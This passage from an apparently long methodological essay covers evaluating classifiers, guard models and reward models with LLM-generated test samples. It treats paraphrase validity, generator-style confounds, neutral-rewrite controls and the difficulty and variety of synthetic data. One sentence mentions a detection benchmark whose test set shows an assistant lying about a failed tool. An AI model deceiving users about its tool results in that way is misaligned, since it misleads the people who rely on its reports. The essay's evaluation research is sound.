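But that estimate is too optimistic, since many STS-B pairs have little in common and are easy to reject. The judge accepted only about 1% of the pairs that people rated below 2.5, but about 23% of those rated from 2.5 to just under 4, which are more like failed paraphrases. With a specificity of 77%, about 93% of the kept paraphrases would be valid. Even 93% may be too high, because a model that treats "unauthorized access" as meaning the same as "anyone" when it writes a paraphrase will probably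 make the same mistake when it judges that paraphrase. STS-B cannot be used to test for this, because Qwen did not write its sentences.

Even a small share of invalid paraphrases can inflate the label flip rate, because an original counts as flipped if the label reverses on just one of its paraphrases. If 7% of paraphrases are invalid and each original has ten, about half of the originals have at least one invalid paraphrase. The refusals that people wrote and checked by hand, which also produced large swings in score, are therefore better evidence of instability than the published flip rates.

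### Instructions, training data and near-duplicates

A sample can have the right label and still not test what the evaluator intended. Zhang and colleagues generated requests that were meant to be implied, but annotators judged only 62.5% of them to be hints rather than explicit requests. Explicit requests are easier to classify, so including them makes a system look better at understanding hints than it is. A program can easily check whether a sample follows some instructions, such as making a text twice as long as the original, but a human or a judge model has to check tone and indirectness.

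A claim that the samples are unfamiliar to the classifier also needs checking. For their MOOD benchmark, Feng and colleagues used an LLM judge to check for the defining property of each test set, such as an assistant lying about a failed tool. The property should appear throughout the test set and nowhere in the training set. The judge usually found it in fewer than 1% of the sampled training conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to judge errors. Such a low rate is hard to interpret without reading the matches, because a judge with 99% specificity would flag 1% of the conversations even if none had the property. If the matches were real, a 1% rate would mean that about 850 of the 85,164 training conversations had the property.

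Feng and colleagues also compared surface features and report that length or complexity alone does not easily distinguish the test sets from familiar conversations. If length did, a detector could score well by flagging long conversations, whatever their content. An evaluator testing a released guard model can usually search only the data its developer has published.

Generators also repeat themselves, and near-duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. If 1,000 samples form groups of $k$ similar texts, and the classifier's results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the samples carry as much information as

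$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, that is 238. Jin and colleagues measured repetition with self-BLEU, the average overlap in word sequences between each message and the rest. For sequences of up to four words, it was 0.594 for their messages and 0.761 for HateCheck's templates. Because it is an average, self-BLEU can hide a few large groups of near-copies, so the evaluator should also look for the most similar pairs. Several rewrites of one original form a group as well, even if their wording differs.

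### When the edit is meant to change the label

A counterfactual is a copy of a text with a small edit meant to change its label. In a positive film review, the generator might change "I left the cinema happy" to "I left the cinema unhappy". If the review still says that the last twenty minutes are the actress's best work, a careful reader might call the review mixed. The label "negative" comes only from the prompt, not from a human annotator. Zhang and colleagues made edits of this kind by negation, and 15% of those checked had failed.

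Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, had several language models edit film reviews, news articles and SNLI's sentence pairs so that the label would change. They scored each edit by whether DistilBERT, the classifier they wanted to explain, changed its output. This is reasonable for finding out what influences a classifier, but it cannot show whether the new labels are right. If a share $g$ of the edits really changes a two-way label and the classifier has accuracy $a$ on the edited texts, the share of changed outputs is

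$$ga + (1-g)(1-a)$$

This has the same form as the label-noise equation, so a result of 80% could come from a perfect generator and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, or from a perfect classifier and a generator that gets 80% of its edits right. Keeping only the counterfactuals that change the classifier's output would be worse, because the classifier would then always score 100%. GPT-4o-mini got the best score, changing DistilBERT's output on 100% of the film reviews, but its edits were not small. Their average edit distance was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no change.

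Bhattacharjee and colleagues left these counterfactuals out of their test sets because they had no human labels for them. Instead, they used edits meant to make a text harder without changing its label, but nobody checked those labels either. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 86.25% on the original SNLI pairs to 80.61% on GPT-4o's versions and 48.6% on Llama 2 13B's. The classifier and the originals were the same, so the gap between the two results must come from the generators. Llama 2 may have written harder sentences or changed the correct label more often. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.35% to 84.76% with Llama 2 13B, and wrong labels on about 10% of the edited reviews would be enough to cause that fall.

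Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using generated samples to find a possible weakness, then having people write or label samples that target it. That seems to be the minimum for label-changing edits. Blind annotators should also be able to answer "mixed" or "neither", so that half-finished edits don't get a definite label.

### A checklist for evaluators

1. Remove refusals, empty outputs and near-duplicates, and count how many there were.
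2. Check by program whether each sample follows any instruction that can be measured, such as length.
3. Search the classifier's training data for the seeds and the generated samples, if the developer has published it.
4. Have three people label a random sample of at least 200 texts blind, and report their agreement along with the share of wrong labels.
5. Filter the full set with an entailment model or a judge from a different model family than the generator, and measure its sensitivity and specificity on the texts from step 4.
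6. Have people label a fresh random sample of the texts that passed, and repeat this for each class and style if the results will be reported separately.
7. Read the classifier's apparent errors and a similar number of its apparent successes before attributing a drop in accuracy to the classifier.

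## Whether a drop in accuracy comes from the intended change or from the generator's style

Suppose an evaluator has a generator rewrite 500 film reviews as social media posts, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 80%. The rewritten reviews have the style the prompt asked for, but they also have the generator's own habits of wording, which appear whatever the prompt asks for. The 12-point drop could come from the classifier being bad at social media posts, from the generator's wording, or from wrong labels if nobody checked them.

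*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with text that six language models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The journalists varied their sentence length more, used a wider vocabulary and expressed stronger negative emotions, such as fear and disgust. The models used more numbers, symbols and pronouns. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and they wrote new text, so a chatbot asked for a paraphrase will have somewhat different habits. The models in *CLEAR*, for example, made arguments more negative. A shift in either direction matters for a sentiment classifier, which measures tone.

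### Detectors that took ChatGPT's style as a sign of fake news

The clearest example of a classifier reacting to the generator is from 2023. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten fake-news detectors, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The training data contained true articles by people, fake articles by people, and fake articles that ChatGPT had written from the titles and descriptions of human-written fakes. The researchers then tested the detectors on all three kinds, and also on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. These are the percentages that four of the detectors labelled correctly on celebrity news:

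| Detector | True, human-written | True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | Fake, human-written | Fake, written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 80.9 | 24.2 | 78.0 | 99.9 |
| BERT-large | 87.4 | 52.6 | 70.1 | 99.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.6 | 38.4 | 67.6 | 99.9 |
| ALBERT-large | 93.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 98.5 |

All ten detectors caught at least 97.9% of ChatGPT's fake articles but at most 78.0% of the human-written ones. None classified more than 58.0% of the paraphrased true articles correctly. Wrong labels probably don't explain the errors on the paraphrases, since the researchers filtered them by hand, and a sample averaged 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

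The training data explains the result, because every ChatGPT article in it was fake. A detector that learned to recognise ChatGPT's style would have been right about all of them. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, this shortcut stopped working. The detectors then labelled 89.5% to 95.1% of the paraphrased true articles correctly, and their accuracy on human-written fakes rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. Su and colleagues don't report how the retrained detectors did on human-written true articles, so some of the gain on fakes may have come with more errors on those articles.

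An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed the problem. ALBERT-large averages 74.7% on the two kinds of human-written articles and 78.3% on the two kinds of ChatGPT articles, so it appears to do slightly better on machine-written text even though its accuracy on true articles fell by 35 points. As with the guard models that read stories, the new style shifted the answers towards one label, so evaluators need to report accuracy separately for each class.

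The experiment is weaker evidence about classifiers in general because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, the bias depends on the training data. A sentiment classifier trained only on reviews from before ChatGPT cannot have learned to associate a generator's style with a label. It may still misclassify some reviews because the phrasing is unfamiliar, but there is no reason to expect its accuracy to drop by 50 points.

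### Smaller losses on paraphrased news

Das and Dodge (2025) later found much smaller effects in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*. They tested 17 detectors on true and false claims about COVID-19 and on paraphrases of those claims by GPT, Llama and Pegasus, an older and smaller paraphrasing model. The paper describes no training on machine-written text, so the detectors probably had no shortcut like the one above. Every detector did worse on every set of paraphrases, but usually by only a few points. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.2% on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% on Llama's and 87.7% on Pegasus's. Across all detectors, the losses ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 points with GPT and from 3.1 to 6.8 points with Pegasus.

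Das and Dodge conclude that paraphrasing makes fake news harder to detect, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that machine-written fakes are easy to catch. But their published scores combine true and false claims, so the detectors may have missed more false claims, flagged more true ones, or both.

Pegasus may have lowered the detectors' accuracy more than the other paraphrasers did because it changed what the claims said, rather than because of its style. By an automatic measure of similarity, GPT's paraphrases were closest in meaning to the originals and Pegasus's were furthest from them. Accuracy also fell least on GPT's paraphrases and most on Pegasus's.

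Das and Dodge also tested the detectors on LIAR, a collection of short statements by politicians with six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". The paraphrases raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. We can learn little from this because no detector got more than 28% of the original statements right, which left little accuracy to lose.

As a possible cause of the errors, the researchers suggest that paraphrasing changes the sentiment. BERT correctly identified one false claim containing words such as "hoax" and "misinformation", but accepted Llama's version, which spoke of an "essential tip". A sentiment model's negative score for the text fell from 0.58 to 0.08. Let $P$ and $N$ be the positive and negative scores for the human-written text ($h$) and the paraphrase ($l$). The shift is

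$$S = (P_h - N_h) - (P_l - N_l)$$

The shift in tone can range from −2 to 2. About 7% of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 claims shifted by more than 0.5 in either direction. Many of these still scored high for similarity in meaning, so a similarity filter can let a change of tone through. The researchers did not check whether the detectors made most of their errors on these texts, so attributing the errors to tone remains a guess.

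### When rewriting makes the task easier

A generator's habits can also help a classifier. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, used these habits to improve classifiers they could not retrain. In their method, LLM-TTA, a language model rewrites each incoming text four times. The classifier labels the original and all four rewrites, and the system averages the five predictions (or takes a vote, for models that don't output probabilities). The rewriting model was Stable Beluga 2, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They tested two prompts, one for a plain paraphrase and one that included 16 texts from the classifier's training data, for a rewrite in their style.

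The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on unfamiliar text. The first two rows are averages over three datasets each.

| Task | Original only | With word substitutions | With paraphrases | With rewrites in the familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1 | 51.8 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| Toxicity | 53.9 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 60.8 |
| News in the style of tweets | 88.6 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.8 |

Rewriting in the familiar style gained BERT 4.3 points on average and T5, another classifier, 2.8 points. Averaging five predictions doesn't explain these gains on its own, because averaging over texts with randomly substituted words gained nothing overall. But Falcon, a language model that classified texts from 16 examples in its prompt, lost 3.0 points with the rewriting method.

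Nearly all of the gain from paraphrases on toxicity comes from one dataset, AdvCivil, an adversarial version of the comments BERT was trained on. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy there from 30.5% to 61.3%, but by less than half a point on the other two datasets. The paraphrases presumably removed the wording that had misled BERT. This helps users, but an evaluator who paraphrased AdvCivil to get more test samples would have made the test much easier and greatly overestimated how well BERT handles such comments.

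There is only weak evidence for the expected explanation, that the rewrites help because they resemble the classifier's training data more closely. O'Brien and colleagues converted texts into numerical vectors and compared the average film review with the average Amazon review, the kind the classifier was trained on. Rewriting the film reviews raised the similarity only from 0.33 to 0.34. The rewrites were still about films, though, and this measure may reflect subject more than wording. The rewrites may also have helped just by being clearer. The published accuracies are for pooled predictions, so they don't show how accurate the classifier was on the rewrites alone.

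Madine (2024), in *Bridging Distribution Gap via Semantic Rewriting with LLMs to Enhance OOD Robustness*, went further and rewrote the training data too. A Llama model put 9,000 Amazon reviews into a neutral, concise and more formal style, with personal anecdotes removed. Madine trained RoBERTa on these rewrites and tested it on texts rewritten with the same prompt. The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of RoBERTa trained and tested on the original texts, and with that of Llama 3 8B labelling the original texts directly:

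| Test set | RoBERTa, original texts | RoBERTa, rewritten texts | Llama 3 8B, original texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (familiar) | 82.6 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| DynaSent | 63.8 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 58.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 40.2 | 67.2 | 62.0 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on tweets rose from little better than guessing among three labels to two thirds. But the experiment changed the training and test data together, and Madine does not report the original classifier's accuracy on rewritten texts, which an evaluator would want to know. Llama may also have done part of the classification. Cutting a rambling tweet down to its essentials requires identifying the writer's opinion, and the neutral sentence Llama produces may state that opinion more plainly than the tweet did.

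When a language model rewrites texts for a test, the rewriting itself can make them easier to classify and so hide a real weakness. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of a set of badly spelled reviews right. If rewriting alone would raise this to 85% by tidying up the spelling, and the new style being tested then lowers it by 8 points, the evaluator measures 77% and reports a drop of 3 points instead of 8.

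### Separating the two effects with a neutral rewrite

A neutral rewrite of each text can separate the generator's effect from that of the style. The evaluator has the same generator rewrite each original twice, once neutrally and once in the target style, and compares accuracy on all three versions. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the classifier gets 92% of the originals right, 88% of the neutral rewrites and 80% of the social media posts. Then

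$$\underbrace{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{target}}}_{12} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{neutral}})}_{4} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{neutral}} - A_{\text{target}})}_{8}$$

The generator accounts for 4 points and the style for 8.

Published tests often lack this control. O'Brien and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 7,600 news summaries in the style of tweets, and they present the result as a way to isolate the effect of writing style. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.6%, but part of that drop could come from GPT-3.5's own style. Another of their results suggests that this part is small. BERT's accuracy fell by only about one point when the system added four plain paraphrases to each original summary. However, those paraphrases came from a different generator, and the original text still counted in the average.

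*Know Thy Judge* has no neutral rewrites either, but its bullet points serve a similar purpose. All four guard models did slightly better on them, so the generator's wording alone probably doesn't explain why three of the models missed more unsafe stories.

The equation above is always true as arithmetic, but calling its two parts "generator" and "style" assumes that the two effects add. This means the generator's habits must lower the classifier's accuracy as much in social media posts as they do in neutral rewrites. That assumption could fail because a generator that writes formal, even sentences when it paraphrases a review may stop doing so when it imitates a teenager. It may also exaggerate the new style.

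A neutral rewrite can also underestimate the generator's effect, because a model told to change nothing may return the text almost word for word. The evaluator should therefore check how much of the wording changed. *RATE* (2024), which uses rewrites to estimate how attributes such as sentiment affect reward models, suggests another control, a second rewrite that reverses the first. If the first rewrite had changed only the sentiment, the second would have returned the reward model's scores to their original distribution, but it did not.

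An evaluator could also have the generator turn the reviews into posts and then back into reviews. If the classifier gets 86% of these round-trip reviews right, the generator accounts for 6 points of the drop and the style for the other 6. The round trip probably overstates the generator's effect, since each text passes through the generator twice and may keep traces of the target style. The generator's true share would then be between 4 and 6 points, and the style's between 6 and 8.

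Human-written samples in the target style test the additivity assumption directly. Suppose people rewrite some of the same reviews as social media posts, and the classifier gets 85% of them right:

| | Review style | Social media style |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 92% | 85% |
| Rewritten by the generator | 88% | 80% |

The social media style lowers accuracy by 7 points in human writing and by 8 in the generator's, so the assumption nearly holds. If the classifier instead got 91% of the human-written posts right, the style as people write it would lower accuracy by only 1 point. Most of the 8-point drop would then come from the way the generator imitates social media. Such imitations can be crude. For example, GPT-3.5 added the hashtag "#Olympics2021" to a news summary written years before those Games.

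This comparison requires people to rewrite the same reviews, because posts from a real site would also differ in subject and difficulty. A few hundred rewrites are enough for a rough answer. If the classifier gets exactly one of the two human-written versions right in 14% of pairs, 200 pairs give a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is enough to distinguish a 7-point loss in accuracy from a 1-point loss, but not from an 8-point loss.

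### A second generator, and generators related to the classifier

Having people write 200 posts takes about ten hours at three minutes each. A quicker check is to repeat the test with a generator from another model family. The evaluator computes the style effect separately for each generator, as accuracy on its neutral rewrites minus accuracy on its restyled ones. If neutral rewriting lowers accuracy by 4 points with one generator and 1 point with the other, but the style lowers it by a further 8 and 7 points, the finding about style doesn't depend on either generator's quirks.

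A drop in accuracy that appears with two generators may still come from habits they share. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that the models' writing differed more from the journalists' than from one another's. Agreement between two generators therefore rules out the peculiarities of one model, but only human-written samples can rule out those of machine writing in general.

The choice of generator matters more when the classifier is itself built on a language model, as ShieldGemma is on Google's Gemma and LLaMA Guard is on Meta's Llama. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) warns that if an audit of résumé-screening software uses the same model family to write and score the résumés, the measured bias may partly be the model's preference for its own style. It recommends using one family to write and another to score.

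Yashwant and colleagues do not measure the stated risk that a drop in accuracy comes from the generator's style rather than the intended change. Their audit ranks candidates with a small embedding model, which compares each résumé with the job description and writes no text. To check whether the generator changed a candidate's qualifications when it was supposed to change only details such as age or gender, they propose comparing the résumé's ranking scores before and after the change. The audit uses the same score to look for bias, so a large difference could mean either that the generator altered the qualifications or that the ranking is biased.

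The COVID-19 experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. Most detectors lost more accuracy on Llama's paraphrases than on GPT's. BERT, for example, lost 2.8 points on Llama's and 0.8 on GPT's. The detector built on Llama instead lost less on Llama's paraphrases (1.2 points against 2.1). Relative to BERT, it therefore did 2.9 points better on Llama's paraphrases than on GPT's. T5, which is unrelated to Llama, also did slightly better on Llama's paraphrases, so the Llama detector's advantage may not come from sharing a model family with the generator.

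There is evidence in the other direction too. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 write the paraphrases for *reWordBench*, and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 lost 16 points on them, twice as much as one built on InternLM2. Madine had Llama 3 8B rewrite Amazon reviews in the style of other Amazon reviews and then classify the rewrites. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 50.0%, though wrong labels may account for part of the drop because the prompt allowed the model to change details. None of these experiments was designed to measure the effect of a shared family, and their results differ on its direction. An evaluator can't correct for an effect of unknown direction, so an unrelated generator is safer.

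### When the classifier's real input is machine-written

Supporters of generated tests reply that many people now write with language models, so a generator's style is itself a real shift. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) supports this. It estimates that in August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, after correcting for the detector's errors.

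The share is higher in astronomy, where traces of a language model appeared in 20% of papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, according to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026). The 2025 figure could be up to 26 percentage points higher, depending on how word use would have changed without language models. A paper counts as assisted even if a model only corrected the grammar of one section, so many of these papers probably contain much less of a model's phrasing than a fully rewritten test sample does.

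If the evaluator knows what share $m$ of the classifier's input is machine-written, the two effects can be combined instead of one being discarded. With the accuracies on social media posts from the table above,

$$A_{\text{expected}} = (1-m) \times 85\% + m \times 80\%$$

If a quarter of the posts are machine-written, expected accuracy is about 84%. Testing only on generated posts would give 80%, which is too pessimistic, and testing only on human-written posts would give 85%. For a guard model that screens a chatbot's responses, the machine-written share $m$ is close to 1.

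The share has to be measured on the classifier's own input, because a figure for web pages is a poor guide to film reviews or private messages. It may also differ between classes. If spammers use language models more than other people do, a spam filter that reacts to machine-written style will catch more spam but also block more honest messages polished with a chatbot. True articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased were wrongly flagged in the same way in 2023. An evaluator therefore needs a separate $m$ for each class.

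Machine-written style also changes over time. In the astronomy papers, "delve" was most common in 2024 and has since fallen back towards its old frequency, while "underscore" and "notably" were still becoming more common in 2026. Rewrites from a 2024 generator are a poor match for what writing assistants produce today, so an evaluator who wants to include the generator's style as a real shift has to generate new samples as the models change.

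## Whether generated samples are as hard and as varied as human writing

A generated film review can have the right label and follow its instructions but still be a weak test of a classifier, because language models tend to use typical phrasing. A model asked for a negative review will usually criticise the plot or the pacing. A real reviewer might write "my dog left the room", which a classifier is more likely to get wrong.

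Training makes this tendency stronger. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research that traces the loss of variety to preference training, in which developers tune a model towards responses that people rated highly. After this stage, a model answered 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark with essentially the same meaning each time. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, reports that rare conditions and dangerous edge cases are a main reason to generate medical text, but are also the hardest to write faithfully because the generator has seen so few examples.

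Suppose sarcastic praise makes up 1% of real reviews and 0.05% of generated ones. A thousand real reviews will contain about ten cases, but a thousand generated reviews have a 61% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the test can't show whether the classifier mislabels sarcastic praise.

### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers convert each text into a numerical vector and calculate the distance $d$ between vectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used two measures:

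$$\text{Remote clique} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j), \qquad \text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The remote clique score is a text's average distance to all the others, and the Chamfer score is its average distance to its nearest neighbour. Take two sets of six reviews, and suppose for simplicity that each review has a position on a line from 0 to 10:

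| Set | Positions | Remote clique | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4.67 | 2.0 |
| Generated | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 9.8, 9.9, 10 | 5.93 | 0.1 |

The generated set consists of two reviews in three versions each, yet it has the higher remote clique score because the two groups are far apart. Only the Chamfer score reflects the repetition. If the classifier treats near-copies alike, the six samples count as two. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 28 percentage points instead of 16.

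Automatic diversity measures are not reliable on their own. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that they capture the surface of a text but reflect its meaning poorly. For example, ten reviews that all complain about pacing may score as varied because each words the complaint differently. An evaluator should therefore also read a hundred samples and count how many different reasons the reviews give for their verdicts.

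### Valid samples that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) make the most direct comparison of difficulty in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets, which ask questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests understanding of what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. After the researchers had revised the prompts many times, one of them judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid.

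Five language models then answered valid generated questions and human-written ones. The CondaQA figures are accuracy in percent, and the DROP figures are F1 scores for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
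| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On average, the models scored about 7 points higher on the generated CondaQA and 21 points higher on the generated DROP. Their ranking stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last to first.

Part of the gap on DROP also arises because the people who wrote the original questions had to find ones that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer. Gill and colleagues did not impose this condition on GPT-4-Turbo. They also kept a generated question only if at least two of three annotators gave the same answer, which may have removed some hard ones. On a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama did worse on the generated set (36.4% against 51.2%). The percentages are consistent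 with samples of only 44 generated and 43 original groups of passages, so that reversal could be due to chance.

Checking validity would not have revealed that the generated items were simpler than the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare the two without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones, and preferred the generated versions for most types of item. The generated items followed the guidelines more closely, apparently because they were simpler.

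These are reading-comprehension tasks, so the gap may be a different size for classifiers. CondaQA is fairly close to a classification task, though, since most of its answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know".

A more recent comparison concerns language models that mark mathematics. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems. They had language models of different abilities write another 224 solutions while playing the part of a student, and human experts marked both sets. Four judge models then marked the same solutions. The table gives the share that each judge misjudged by at least two points:

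| Judge | Solutions by language models | Solutions by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A developer who tested Gemini only on imitated student answers would have underestimated its rate of serious errors by more than half. The rubric did not cause these errors, because two human markers never differed by two points or more on a sample of 50 student answers. But the students' answers were handwritten and transcribed by software, so some of the difficulty may come from transcription errors that the researchers' checks missed.

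The imitation students' mistakes were more uniform than real students' mistakes and easier to predict. When the errors were represented as vectors, the average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.114 for the imitation students and 0.176 for real students. To measure predictability, Mao and colleagues split each error into steps and measured the probability another language model gave the next step. They scored each step by its most probable word, and the scores averaged 0.33 for the generated errors and 0.11 for the real students' errors.

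Wording explains little of this gap. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly misjudged student answers in a standard format but kept the reasoning, the judge still misjudged 88.9% of them by two points or more. The researchers had picked these answers because the judge got them wrong, so it would probably have scored a few of them more accurately on a second attempt even without the rewriting.

This is a reason to rewrite human texts instead of generating samples from scratch, because a rewrite can keep a difficulty that no generator would have produced. Rewriting preserves the difficulty only when it lies in the content. When O'Brien and colleagues paraphrased adversarial comments, whose difficulty lay largely in their wording, BERT's accuracy doubled.

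Generated samples are not always easier. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested whether language models notice contradictions between documents, using 282 contradictions made for the test and 27 that occurred naturally. The models' success rates differed by only 3.8 points between the two kinds. But with only 27 natural cases, the confidence intervals extend up to 20 points in either direction, so a gap as large as the one on CondaQA remains possible. In *Syn-STARTS* (2025), three clinical experts could not distinguish generated emergency cases from expert-written ones, and models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.92). This is good evidence that the generated cases are realistic, but two sets can rank models similarly and still differ in difficulty, as happened with DROP.

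An evaluator who asks a model for harder samples needs a way to check that they are harder. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were meant to be hard, then rated 384 of them medium. It also rated most real hard problems easy, so its ratings are weak evidence of how hard its own problems were. The error rates of several classifiers are a better measure. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), models' accuracy on official programming tests fell from 52.4% for the easiest problems to 24.1% for the hardest. It fell only from 51.8% to 48.4% on one set of generated tests, and from 42.8% to 28.0% on the most difficult generated set. The generated tests used only small inputs, which may account for part of the difference.

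Natural samples can also be too easy. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which checks the output of educational software, first included random real cases in its test pool. True failures were so rare among these cases that they barely affected the results, and the paper switched to generated cases modelled on problems that users had reported. CondaQA and DROP are hard because people designed them to be. A generated set can be easier than those and still harder than a random sample of ordinary traffic.

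### When generators match people and when they don't

How well generated text substitutes for human writing depends heavily on the task. Li, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write training data for ten classification tasks, which crowd workers ranked by how much the label depends on personal interpretation. The researchers trained BERT on either real or generated texts and tested it on real ones. For news topics, a fairly objective task, accuracy was 95.3% with real training data and 89.3% with generated data. The drop was larger for humour, from 97.0% to 61.7%, and for sarcasm, from 90.3% to 51.2%.

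The generated texts were generally less varied than the real ones, and the difference in Chamfer score was larger for the subjective tasks. This fits the idea that GPT-3.5 produced only a few kinds of joke. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since a headline written to be sarcastic may not be. Showing GPT-3.5 a few real examples raised BERT's accuracy to 87.0% on humour and to 81.9% on ironic tweets, where training on real data gave 73.9%. The 2023 experiment concerns training data, but a generated test set would probably lack the same cases.

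In the same year, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, reached a more favourable result. They repeated an earlier study in which crowd workers had paraphrased banking requests, with ChatGPT in place of the workers. In one condition the writers only received a sentence to paraphrase. In the other they also had to avoid certain overused words. Tree edit distance measures how much the grammatical structures of two sentences differ:

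| Writer and instructions | Paraphrases kept | Different words | Average tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, plain | 5,649 | 946 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT, plain | 5,170 | 1,218 | 19.0 |
| Crowd workers, forbidden words | 5,941 | 1,487 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, forbidden words | 5,143 | 1,656 | 18.4 |

ChatGPT's paraphrases used more words and more varied structures than human ones in both conditions. Cegin and colleagues also trained BERT on paraphrases for five other intent datasets and tested it on the remaining original requests. On three datasets, training on ChatGPT's paraphrases gave clearly higher accuracy than training on human ones (for example, 87.6% against 79.5% on flight requests). Accuracy was about the same on the other two. These public datasets may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would have helped it.

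The two results are compatible because the human texts differ. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's output with texts that people had written for their own reasons. Cegin and colleagues compared it with paraphrases by crowd workers, who earned about five cents for each one and had little reason to be inventive. The instructions mattered as much as the writer, since crowd workers who were told not to use certain words used a larger vocabulary than ChatGPT did without that restriction.

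A large vocabulary is also weak evidence that a test is good. About 5% of ChatGPT's paraphrases were odd, such as a request for "the telephone directory of my financial establishment". ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical forms, and it never replaced a name with an equivalent one, so "NY" stayed "NY" in every paraphrase. Crowd workers did make such changes. An evaluator who wants to test whether a classifier handles slang or abbreviations has to ask the model for them explicitly.

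*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites later findings that the size of the gap between people and models depends on the task, and that differences in originality depend more on the prompt than on the model. For each new prompt, evaluators should therefore compare the variety of the generated samples with that of the same number of human texts, instead of relying on the generator's reputation.

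### More variety, more wrong labels

Evaluators can force a generator to vary its output, but the labels then become less reliable. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested two methods with a version of GPT-3 on eight classification tasks. One was raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words more often. The other, logit suppression, lowers the probability of the words the generator has already used most. Both methods increased variety and reduced the share of texts that matched their intended label, and logit suppression had a larger effect on both. For example, a generator that has to write a positive review without the usual words of praise may write one that isn't clearly positive.

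The trade-off may be milder than it looks, because Chung and colleagues checked the labels for seven of the tasks with a classifier trained on the original data. Such a classifier is likely to make more mistakes on unusual texts, so some of the labels it counted as wrong may have been correct.

They then tried two corrections on the varied data and measured the accuracy of BERT classifiers trained on the results. Replacing wrong labels raised accuracy by 14.4 points when they had varied the data with both methods together. They used a model in place of a human labeller, so the gain with real people might be larger or smaller. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels did not consistently raise accuracy, perhaps because it also removed useful texts near the boundary between two labels.

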